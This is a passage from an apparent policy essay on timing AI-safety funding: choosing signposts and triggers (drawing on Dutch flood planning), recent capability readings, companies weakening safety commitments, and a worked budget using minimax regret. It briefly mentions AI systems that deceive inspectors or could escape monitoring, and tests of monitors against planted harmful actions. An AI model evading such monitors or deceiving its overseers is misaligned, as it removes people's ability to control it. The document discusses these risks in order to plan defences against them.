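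The EU's AI Act has a different version of this problem. Regulators can update much of it, but they can't shift its focus from models to the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and must meet all the duties that come with it.

Winter and Bullock propose that legislators set the purpose and limits of a power and let an agency update the technical definition. This suits a long wait, because any threshold based on cost or computing power will go out of date several times. But the agency needs competent staff, so a country that lets its testing centre decline loses part of the benefit of a flexible law.

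### Safety work that speeds AI up

Some preparation could make advanced AI arrive sooner, since alignment methods such as preference training also make better products. Tests can have a similar effect, because a good measure of ability gives developers something to aim for. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its results for o3. The episode shows how much a developer can want a good test, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

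If companies would pay for a project anyway because it improves their products, a funder's grant adds little safety and may speed up AI, so the money is better spent elsewhere. Funding tests of whether inspectors can catch a deceptive system is usually safer than funding tests of mathematical skill. The inspection tests can still help a company sell its products, but they also let everyone else see when its safeguards fail.

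### Warnings that seem to come too early

People who warn of a danger that doesn't arrive when expected may find it harder to persuade others later. Bostrom writes that campaigners may lose credibility if governments refuse their call for a pause and no catastrophe follows. He adds that governments may instead agree to a pause too early, decide that it achieved nothing, and refuse another when it would help. But he also thinks calls for a pause could do some good, because governments that reject one may fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

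Publicly predicting that transformative AI will arrive soon does the most harm if the wait is long. If the median wait is twelve years and the chance of arrival is the same every year, a prediction that it will arrive within four years has a 79% chance of being wrong. Even with a median of four years, the chance is 50%. The prediction may have been a reasonable way to describe a serious risk, but most of the audience will remember only that it failed.

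Staying silent is also risky, because few officials will begin slow preparations without a warning. The best protection is to state the probability and recommend steps worth taking even if AI comes late. An official who requests a testing team because there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within four years can still defend the request in 2031 if the AI hasn't arrived, whereas one who promised a catastrophe by 2030 probably can't, and the team may lose its budget as a result.

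## Choosing signposts and setting triggers

A core team is useful only if somebody notices when to expand it. The team's funders must choose which signposts to watch and what reading will trigger the next stage. Flood planners have tested such choices on real rivers and coasts, and found that a sensible-looking signpost can fail to show the change they most need to detect.

### What makes a signpost useful

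Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) give four criteria for choosing signposts in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*. A signpost is relevant if it changes when the danger changes, and observable if people can measure it accurately and without much noise. A set of signposts is complete if it covers every uncertainty that could make the plan fail, and parsimonious if it does so with as few signposts as possible.

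More relevant signposts are often harder to observe. The most relevant sign that hundred-year floods are becoming more common would be more of those floods, but planners would need a very long record to notice the change. They have to watch something that happens more often and is less directly connected to the danger.

Raso and colleagues imagined that in 1985 Niamey, the capital of Niger, had planned to raise its levees if the risk of flooding exceeded once in 25 years. They used real river data up to 2013 to see when two signposts would have prompted the city to act. The first, the average of the yearly peak flows over 15 years, gave an early warning when it started to rise in 1997, but it hardly changes if floods become more variable without becoming larger on average. The second, the highest flow in 25 years, responds to both changes, but it stayed below even the lowest possible trigger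 until 2010. Both had passed their triggers by 2012, but Raso and colleagues concluded that the signal was not clear-cut, and that officials could still have raised the levees needlessly or failed to raise them when necessary.

Adding signposts doesn't always add evidence. Two signposts that respond to the same change give what Raso and colleagues call "an illusory sense of confirmation". This problem is common with AI benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, merges many benchmarks into one scale, so a record on the index and a record on one of its benchmarks largely reflect the same progress.

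Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen helped to design the signposts for the Dutch national flood programme. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (2018), they add that a signal has to come early enough to use, convince the people who must act on it, and fit how their institutions make decisions. A signpost close to the cause, such as sea level, often gives an earlier signal than one close to the harm, such as flood damage, but is less likely to convince a minister. For AI, test scores are close to the cause and serious accidents are close to the harm, so a planner who wants indisputable evidence may get it too late.

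### False alarms and missed signals

Setting a trigger too low causes needless work, and setting it too high may bring the work too late. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) measures both errors for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam in the north of the Netherlands. In the paper's example, the Dutch government could raise the dam around 2050 if the risk of failure had grown, or remove part of it to make room for nature if the risk had fallen.

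The rate of sea-level rise detected a faster-rising sea almost perfectly, but it was nearly useless if storms became stronger instead, because the readings then looked almost the same as today's. The highest water level each year, averaged over 20 years, could detect both dangers, and the trigger that cost least on average was between 2.3 and 2.6 metres. But it couldn't reliably show that the dam had become safer than necessary. Adding data from four neighbouring stations reduced the risk of error without eliminating it. AI planners may also find that their evidence is good enough to justify more preparation but too weak to justify less.

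When no trigger keeps both errors low, Raso and colleagues recommend building protection that works in most futures without waiting for a signal. Haasnoot and colleagues agree that waiting can be too risky when a measure takes a long time and being late would do great damage. Training alignment researchers is a clear example of such a measure.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on the cost of acting. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a trend strong if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, and weak if chance would produce it 5% to 25% of the time. A weak trend may be enough to start preparing, while a large construction project normally needs a strong one.

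In the earlier example of inspecting AI systems that reason without words, the core team was worth funding if the chance of a switch to such systems was above 8.3%, and the full programme if it was above 56%. Suppose the funder starts at 5% and receives a signal that a switch is coming, from a source that is right 80% of the time whether or not one is. That signal raises the chance to 17%, which is enough to fund the core team. A second independent signal of the same quality raises it to 46%, and a third to 77%, which is enough for the full programme. If all three came from the same data, the chance would still be about 17%.

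### How far below the tipping point to set the trigger

A trigger has to fire early enough for people to notice it, decide what to do and finish the work before conditions reach the tipping point. For a signpost that rises over time,

trigger = tipping point − rate of change × (detection time + decision time + lead time)

Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If an organisation needs six months to notice and confirm a reading, six months to agree on a response and eighteen months to carry it out, the total delay is 2.5 years. At that rate, the trigger should be 14 × 2.5 = 35 points below the tipping point.

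This margin is too small if progress speeds up in the meantime. The table shows the margin, in index points, for different delays and rates.

| Total delay | 14 points a year | 28 points a year | 14 points a year, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 | 28 | 20 |
| 2.5 years | 35 | 70 | 94 |
| 5 years | 70 | 140 | 626 |

The last figure is so large that a trigger would be pointless. Anyone who takes that kind of acceleration seriously should start five-year projects now or drop them. For shorter projects, a core team is valuable partly because it shortens the lead time. If preparation cut that time from eighteen months to six, the margin at the current rate would fall from 35 points to 21, and the funder could wait longer for better evidence.

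In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, up from 169. An organisation using a 35-point margin should already be acting on any tipping point at 209 or below. But nobody knows which scores correspond to tipping points such as the failure of monitoring.

A better trigger for monitoring would use a direct test. Suppose monitors catch 95% of the harmful actions that testers plant, the share they catch falls by five percentage points a year, and 80% is the lowest acceptable level. If a replacement for monitoring takes two years to prepare, developers should start work on it when the share falls to 90%. These numbers are invented, but companies could measure real ones for each new model.

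### The latest readings

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). The latest score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. METR analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The index record comes from *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, and the task lengths are the ones Cotra discussed in March.

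| Signpost | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169, previous record | 174, November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Programming tasks that AI completes half the time | 5 hours, January 2026 | About 12 hours, ten weeks later | Cotra |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | Mazeika and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by AI | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic |
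| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Steady fall, 2022–2025 | Falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 | METR |
| Inventing a training method | No earlier reading | 2% and 15% of the human method's gain, October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The Epoch index is the easiest of these to follow and has no maximum score, but public models' scores lag behind the capabilities of companies' internal models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's latest data, the company has three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is significantly more capable than Fable 5.2. Outside planners should add this lag to their detection time.

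Task length is more relevant to how long AI can work alone, but the twelve-hour estimate is too uncertain for a precise trigger. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The share of AI research led by AI is probably the most important signpost of a sudden acceleration. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners reconsider long timelines if AI automates more than 50% of AI research, or if it can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Anthropic's share would reach 50% around February 2027 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points a month, or in October 2026 if it followed the steeper path typical of a new technology. But the 26% figure relies on ratings by the company's own models, and humans still supervised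 the work.

Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because the details could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have resolved the question. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations regular access, which would make the figures easier to check.

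Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve, but warned that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

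Loss leaves out a lot, as some older models show. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 with almost the same loss, though they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured loss by altering the training or the test format, and that a limit based on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Loss is therefore useful as one signpost among several, but would make a poor limit on its own.

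Investment and computing power are easier to observe, and Sarma and colleagues rate both as highly robust signals. The current signals conflict. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). But Anthropic's November filing showed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). AI orders and supply agreements also take up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December. Share prices can change in a day, so a planner should give more weight to factories and data centres under construction.

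Measures of computing power may reveal less about capability than people assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations each, and that outsiders usually overestimate the figure. If better methods account for so much of the progress, a shortage of chips might not delay advanced AI for long.

Epoch's invention test is the most encouraging evidence for people who expect advanced AI to take decades, since it suggests that AI still struggles to find new ideas. The test is hard to repeat because each new round needs an unpublished discovery. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

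### When a benchmark gives too little warning

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation published it in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

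Scores on a test like this usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero for a long time, rise quickly and then flatten out near the maximum. On such a curve, the ratio of points scored to points missed doubles at regular intervals. For ARC-AGI-3, this ratio rose from about 1:99 to 70:30 in eight months, doubling roughly every month.

At that rate, a planner who had set a trigger at 10% to prepare for a score of 70% would have had about four and a half months of warning. Getting 2.5 years of warning would have required a trigger at about 0.0000002%, which no test could measure. The Remote Labor Index has moved more slowly, but a trigger at 10% would still have given only about seven months' warning before the latest score.

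A capability may therefore be close even when AI scores low on a test of it, because the test may be too hard to register progress AI is already making. Planners can partly solve this by using tests of graded difficulty, or a scale such as the Epoch index that combines easy and hard tests. They can also prepare enough in advance to respond within a few months.

### Signs of a longer wait or a new paradigm

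No single reading in the table clearly suggests that advanced AI is decades away. The next table lists some readings that would, along with signs of a new paradigm and signs that advanced AI may arrive earlier. Its numbers are judgements that planners should adjust to their own delays.

| Signal | What it suggests | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The Epoch index rises by less than 5 points a year for two years, and unreleased models show the same slowdown | A longer wait | Pay for more doctorates, theory and slow institution-building |
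| Companies cut spending on chips and data centres for two years | A longer wait, unless methods are improving quickly | Save more for later, but keep testing teams together |
| AI repeatedly fails to match new human methods it has not seen | People remain essential to AI research | Keep training people, and delay less work in the hope of AI help |
| Capability rises quickly while loss hardly changes | A new way of training | Repeat the tests of monitoring and inspection |
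| A system that is not a language model learns new tasks with much less data | A possible new paradigm | Expand core teams working on it, and recalculate the transfer of current projects |
| AI leads more than half of research at a leading company, and outsiders confirm it | An earlier arrival | Move money to work that can finish within a year or two, and ask governments to prepare limits |

Some of these signals are informative only in combination. When OpenAI moved from GPT-4o to o1, for example, the loss was not unusual, and the capability score by itself looked like another year of strong progress. Together they showed that a new kind of training had started to matter.

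Public test scores could also make advanced AI seem further away than it is. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety measures could catch up. If other companies did the same, public scores would level off while unreleased systems kept improving. Planners should therefore require stronger evidence to cut preparation than to expand it.

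### Whether earlier triggers would have fired

One way to test the approach is to imagine what a careful planner would have chosen in 2020 or 2023, and see what happened.

| Possible trigger | Set in | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on the MMLU exam | 2020 | Fired in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86% |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | 2020 | Fired in September 2026 |
| AI completes eight-hour programming tasks half the time | 2023 | Probably fired in early 2026 |
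| AI doubles the speed of AI research at a leading company | 2023 | Close, on METR's November estimate |
| AI clearly raises economic growth or unemployment | 2020 or 2023 | Has not fired |

The exam would have given the most useful warning. Doctoral students recruited when it fired would not have graduated yet, but a funder could have had several new research teams working by now. The exam was also the least trustworthy of the five. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training, so a planner might have dismissed the result as a false alarm.

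The mathematics trigger looked very cautious in 2020 but turned out to be late, because AI was already leading a quarter of Anthropic's research by the time the trigger fired. The programming trigger was ambiguous because the estimate's range began at five hours. An official who waited for economic effects would still be waiting. That may be reasonable for unemployment insurance but not for monitoring AI systems that could escape control.

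The 35-point margin does fairly well on the same test. If monitoring had failed when the index reached its current record of 174, the trigger would have been 139. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, passed that level with a score of 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index, so planners would have had about two years of warning instead of the planned 2.5. This is only a rough check because the two versions of the index may not match exactly, but the shortfall shows why planners should use a rate somewhat above the recent average.

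Noticing a signal also doesn't guarantee a response. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that planners should use indicators to structure regular reviews rather than treat them as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response.

### Why companies rewrite their triggers

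AI companies have been trying out triggers in practice since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their "if-then commitments", in which a company promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous capability. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, the company would tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

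Anthropic's first policy of this kind, from September 2023, promised that the company would stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main justification was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

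Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if rivals made no similar ones. A reader replied by quoting an earlier description of if-then commitments, which included a promise to delay development "if needed" and made no explicit exception based on what rivals did. But the same description warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, so that they would bind only the responsible companies.

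Anthropic's reason is serious, and Tan's model of a race shows why a company might reach the same conclusion even if it feared a catastrophe. But the problem was foreseeable in 2023. The company was free to drop the promised pause, and it did so just as the models were becoming more dangerous, so anyone whose wider plan relied on the pause lost it. Planners should treat a company's promise to stop even if its rivals don't as temporary, unless a law or an agreement with those rivals supports it.

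Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. It delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, moved more than 100 staff to safety work and asked Congress for rules, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news. The commercial cost of a short delay may therefore be lower than companies fear. But a fixed delay is much easier to accept than the original promise, which would have stopped development until the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

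Other companies have changed their triggers too. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety policies. Of the 306 important changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Where a company had published an account of its changes, 64% of all important changes, including new commitments, could not be fully identified from that account. Companies were also more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one.

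Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that sped up AI research "substantially", such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. A later version removed the doubling and the dates, and referred only to "historical rates". Outsiders could have compared the original threshold with METR's estimate for Anthropic, but the new wording contains nothing they can measure. Anthropic's February revision made 86 important changes, and its public explanation left out 27 of them completely.

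These numbers need some caution because Zhu was the only human to judge the changes and used AI models for the first pass and the checks, though other models reached similar overall results. A weaker commitment can also be a better one if the old version was based on a mistake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which found that xAI had weakened promises about outside testing, also argues that outsiders can't tell whether a company is learning or backsliding unless it explains each change.

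People can also work around a trigger without removing it. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) describes a water company that required central approval for replacements above a certain price. Its engineers ordered the parts separately to stay below the limit, which made repairs quicker but more expensive. A developer with a strict limit on pretraining loss could similarly work around it by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

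### Who has to act

The Dutch flood programme has a group of ten experts who look for signals, and its plan names the body that should collect the data for each signpost. Haasnoot and colleagues found that officials accepted the system more readily once they knew why each signpost was there. The officials also preferred a short main list, partly inspired by the ten indicators for the Thames, with supporting data kept separately for analysts.

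The division of labour should be clearer in AI because the people with the best information are often those a trigger would restrict. Companies can measure their unreleased models, but outside evaluators should check the results. A foundation can't demand access as a government can, but it can decide in advance how it will change its spending if a trigger is met. It can also keep its word more easily than a company can, since it doesn't lose market share to a rival by expanding a research programme.

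Hermans and colleagues distinguish technical signposts, which experts can interpret, from political ones, which depend on what people want and have to involve the decision-makers. Choosing a trigger is also partly political. Raso and colleagues note that acting too early harms different people than acting too late. A company loses revenue if a false alarm delays its model, but the public bears most of the harm if the alarm comes too late, so the company shouldn't set that trigger alone.

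Sarma and colleagues' warning against automatic trip wires is strongest for expensive or irreversible steps, such as halting development across an industry. Small steps can be automatic. A foundation might write a trigger like this:

> If outside evaluators confirm in two successive readings that AI leads more than half of the research at a leading company, the research director will release $10 million for the core team within 30 days, unless the board votes to stop the payment.

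This trigger specifies the reading, the person, the money and the deadline, and the payment goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it. A government could use the same kind of trigger to increase testing temporarily, but a decision to restrict a model would normally need a fresh judgement.

Planners should also expect to revise their triggers as tests become outdated and new dangers appear. Anthropic changed its policy at least four more times between February and July 2026, and published a marked-up copy showing each change. California's law requires large developers to justify an important revision within 30 days, and the European code of practice asks for a record of how and why the policy changed. Zhu argues that developers should also have to list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A foundation could follow the same rule voluntarily, and have someone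 who doesn't spend the money approve any change that would make a trigger harder to reach.

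## A worked plan under three sets of arrival odds

Suppose a foundation has $20 million a year for alignment work, starting in January 2027, and is considering four measures. The foundation and its numbers are invented, but the numbers roughly follow the lead times and transfer estimates discussed earlier. "Public institutions" here means helping governments build technical teams, for example by paying for fellowships.

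The staff divide the future into three periods when transformative AI could arrive: within 5 years, in 5 to 20 years, or later. They estimate how much benefit each measure would bring for the same amount of money if it is ready in time and developers still build AI as they do now, with the benefit of tools for today's models set at 1. They then estimate each measure's chance of being ready in time and its transfer for each period, listed here from earliest to latest arrival.

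| Measure | Benefit | Chance of being in time | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for today's models | 1 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 90%, 50%, 20% |
| Training researchers | 2 | 10%, 90%, 100% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| Foundational theory | 3 | 0%, 30%, 100% | 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Public institutions | 1.5 | 40%, 100%, 100% | 90%, 80%, 60% |

The 3 for theory is generous, given how little influence theory has had so far. A measure's value is

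benefit × the sum, over the three periods, of (probability of arrival × chance of being in time × transfer)

If the odds of early, middle and late arrival are 50%, 30% and 20%, the value of training researchers is

2 × (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.7) = 2 × 0.401 = 0.80

The staff disagree about the odds, so they repeat the calculation with two other sets. The 50/30/20 odds are close to Kokotajlo's forecast of last March, and the 75/15/10 odds account for how much earlier his forecasts have moved since then. The 20/30/50 odds match Ord's roughly one in five chance of arrival within five years, but put more weight on a long wait than he does.

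| Measure | 50/30/20 | 75/15/10 | 20/30/50 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for today's models | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Training researchers | 0.80 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 0.28 |
| Foundational theory | 0.52 | 0.26 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Public institutions | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

### Choosing by regret

A measure's regret is how far its value falls below that of the best choice under the same odds. At 75/15/10, for example, tools are the best choice, with a value of 0.77. Training has a value of 0.49, so its regret is 0.28. The last column gives each measure's largest regret across the three sets of odds.

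A funder who can't choose between the sets of odds can pick the measure with the smallest maximum regret, a rule planners call minimax regret or "least worst regret". Britain's National Grid has used it to decide each year which electricity network reinforcements to start, as Anderson and Zachary (2022) report in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Here the rule favours public institutions because they are never far behind the best measure, although they are the best choice only at 50/30/20, and then by less than 0.01.

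*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a common mistake. Ord is thinking mainly of people who avoid a five-year project because they would feel foolish if AI overtook it. The table measures a different kind of regret, but his objection still applies. If the staff considered the three sets of odds equally plausible, training would be worth 0.82 on average and institutions 0.80, so a funder who wanted only the best average result would choose training. Choosing institutions to minimise regret would lower the average by only 0.02.

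The rule has two more serious weaknesses. The first is that it depends heavily on the most extreme odds in the table. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) proves that, in a common type of planning problem, two extreme scenarios essentially determine the result. Similarly, none of the four maximum regrets here comes from the 50/30/20 odds. If the staff member most pessimistic about early preparation had argued for 16/30/54 instead of 20/30/50, the maximum regret for institutions would have risen to 0.28, slightly above training's, and the rule would have favoured training.

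Removing an option that nobody was going to choose can also change the choice. Without tools, institutions become the best choice at 75/15/10, and training's maximum regret falls from 0.28 to 0.18. Institutions still have a maximum regret of 0.25, so the foundation should now choose training. Anderson and Zachary warn that people can exploit this. An adviser who wanted more money for institutions would only have to keep tools on the list. The foundation should therefore use the rule to find measures that do badly under some odds, not to choose between two that score almost the same.

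### Why a mixture does better

The foundation can split its money between training and institutions. Compared with the best choice, institutions do worst when late arrival is likely, and training does worst when early arrival is likely. Giving 36% to training and 64% to institutions would make the maximum regret 0.16, lower than for either measure alone. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, describes the same effect in medicine. If a disease kills everyone who goes untreated, and doctors know that one of two treatments works but not which, giving each to half the population guarantees that half survive. If each treatment is equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is the same as when everyone gets the same treatment. Manski thinks people can reasonably prefer either policy.

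The case for a mixture is stronger if each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The first million dollars spent on training supports the most promising students and the best supervisors, while the tenth million goes to weaker applicants. Since training and institutions have almost the same value at 50/30/20, the foundation should switch from one to the other as soon as the best opportunities in the first run out.

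The foundation can divide its money by the rule used earlier for arrival dates, giving each measure a share of the budget proportional to its value. At 50/30/20, the four values add up to 2.77, so training should get 0.80/2.77, or 29%. The rule gives the following budgets, rounded, in millions of dollars a year.

| Measure | Starting budget (50/30/20) | Early budget (75/15/10) | Late budget (20/30/50) |
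|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for today's models | 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Training researchers | 6 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Foundational theory | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Public institutions | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The budgets differ much less than the odds. Raising the chance of early arrival from 50% to 75% moves only $2.5 million a year, an eighth of the total. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) found something similar in a more detailed model of when to spend. Changing the odds of short timelines by less than ten percentage points brought little or no benefit, while correcting a large mistake about them improved the modelled result by about 20% to 40%. The foundation's staff therefore needn't settle whether the chance of early arrival is 45% or 55% before they approve the first grants.

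A foundation that trusted its estimates even less might give each measure $5 million. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result from finance that an even split is roughly the safest choice when all options are highly and similarly uncertain. The starting budget is fairly close to an even split.

Splitting the money makes less sense for a small funder. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes an exception to splitting when fixed costs are large, and a government testing team has to be large enough to run tests. With $1 million a year, the foundation would probably do better to fund one measure. Ord also thinks individuals and organisations can specialise as long as somebody covers each plausible arrival date. If other funders already pay generously for tools, this foundation can spend less on them.

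### One trigger for each direction

The foundation starts with the 50/30/20 budget and agrees on two triggers in advance.

- **Early trigger:** outside evaluators find twice in a row, by the same method, that AI makes a leading company's programmers at least five times as fast. The foundation then uses the early budget for two years, after which it returns to the starting budget unless the board decides otherwise.
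- **Late trigger:** in 2033 or later, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by less than 5 points a year for two years, and outside evaluators confirm that unreleased models have slowed down too. The foundation then uses the late budget and reviews it every year.

The early trigger uses coding speed because the AI Futures Project considers it the best single guide to when an automated coder will arrive. In the project's August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies about twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to making them about 20 times as fast. He expected the gain over normal speed to double every five months. At that rate, AI would make programmers five times as fast by about June 2027, roughly eleven months before the automated coder arrives.

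That estimate is uncertain. METR's trial suggested a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 times in an April survey. The trigger requires the same method both times. Otherwise, it could fire only because the evaluators had asked different people.

The late trigger's date comes from Ord, who suggests that if extremely powerful AI hasn't arrived by the early or mid-2030s, better algorithms alone may not be enough to reach AGI. A slowdown in 2028 would be weaker evidence, because companies might just be waiting for new data centres.

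If the foundation also has savings, it should keep some of them for the early trigger. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a funder who receives a warning shortly before AGI arrives. Compared with no warning, the result was 36% better if the funder spent a tenth of its money in the final six months, and 56% better if it spent a fifth in the final year. Their model assumes that the warning reveals the arrival date, so most of this benefit would disappear if the warning were often wrong. In most of their scenarios, though, funders should have been spending between 5% and 35% of their savings each year, when the actual rate was at most 3%.

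### If transformative AI arrives in 2029

Suppose the early trigger fires in December 2027 and transformative AI arrives two years later. The foundation spends $20 million in 2027 under the starting budget and $40 million in 2028 and 2029 under the early budget. It spends the extra money on tools to get existing methods into use and on detailed plans based on them, which Forethought considers most valuable if advanced AI comes soon.

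This comparison counts $1 million spent on tools that work perfectly as one point and ignores diminishing returns. The $18.5 million for tools produces 16.7 points, and the $18 million for institutions produces 9.7. The $15 million for training produces only 2.7 points because few of the new researchers are ready. The $8.5 million for theory produces none. The total is 29 points, compared with 25 if the foundation had kept its starting budget throughout.

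If the foundation had known the date from the start, it could have spent all $60 million on tools and earned up to 54 points, though fewer in practice because the best projects would run out. Critics in 2029 could fairly say that the theory grants achieved nothing, but the foundation could have avoided that loss only by betting on early arrival when it thought the chance was 50%. The trigger helped less than it could have because it fired a year into the plan. A lower trigger, at three times normal speed, would have fired sooner but caused more false alarms.

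### If it arrives in 2050

Suppose the early trigger fires in December 2027 in this case too, but progress then slows. AI writes most code, but companies still need people to decide what to build and which experiments to run. The foundation uses the early budget for two years and then returns to the starting budget.

If AI arrives late, the starting budget earns 21 points a year and the early budget 17.6, so that false alarm loses 6.8 points over two years. This is less than 5% of the 147 points the starting budget would have earned from 2027 through 2033. The foundation could lose more by cancelling doctoral students' places when the alarm goes off, because those students wouldn't come back in 2030. It should instead make the cut by taking on fewer new students.

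The old trigger is useless because AI already makes programmers more than five times as fast. In 2030 the board replaces it with a higher one, such as 15 times. At the end of 2033 the late trigger fires, and the foundation moves to the late budget, which earns 24.9 points a year for late arrival, 19% more than the starting budget. Students who start a doctorate in 2034 finish around 2040 and have ten years to do research and train others.

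The foundation can't keep the late budget unchanged until 2050, though. The staff have to repeat the calculation every few years with new odds, lead times and transfer estimates. In 2045, "within 5 years" means by 2050, and tools for the models of 2045 may transfer very well to the AI of 2050. If the new early trigger fires in 2048, the foundation moves money into tools again, this time for the systems that are about to matter. By then it will have spent about $107 million on theory, most of it since 2034, so it should have checked along the way whether anyone was using the results.

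Manski recommends changing shares gradually in this way. In one of his examples, a school district doesn't know whether its new summer programme helps. It starts with 32.5% of its students in the programme and raises the share to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100% as results come in. A funder can also learn from a mixture, for example by seeing whether its trainees find research jobs or its tools work on new models. But it can't use a mixture to learn which measure prevents a catastrophe. Manski acknowledges the same limit for climate policy, because everyone shares the same planet.

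### The number that changes the ranking most easily

British government economists use the term "switching value" for how much an assumption must change to alter a decision, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on it. The table shows what would put training ahead of institutions at 50/30/20, with everything else unchanged.

| Assumption | In the plan | Training comes first if it is |
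|---|---|---|
| Benefit of training | 2 | Above 2.02 |
| Benefit of institutions | 1.5 | Below 1.485 |
| Chance that training is in time for early arrival | 10% | Above 10.9% |
| Chance that institutions are in time for early arrival | 40% | Below 38.8% |
| Transfer of training if arrival is late | 70% | Above 72% |

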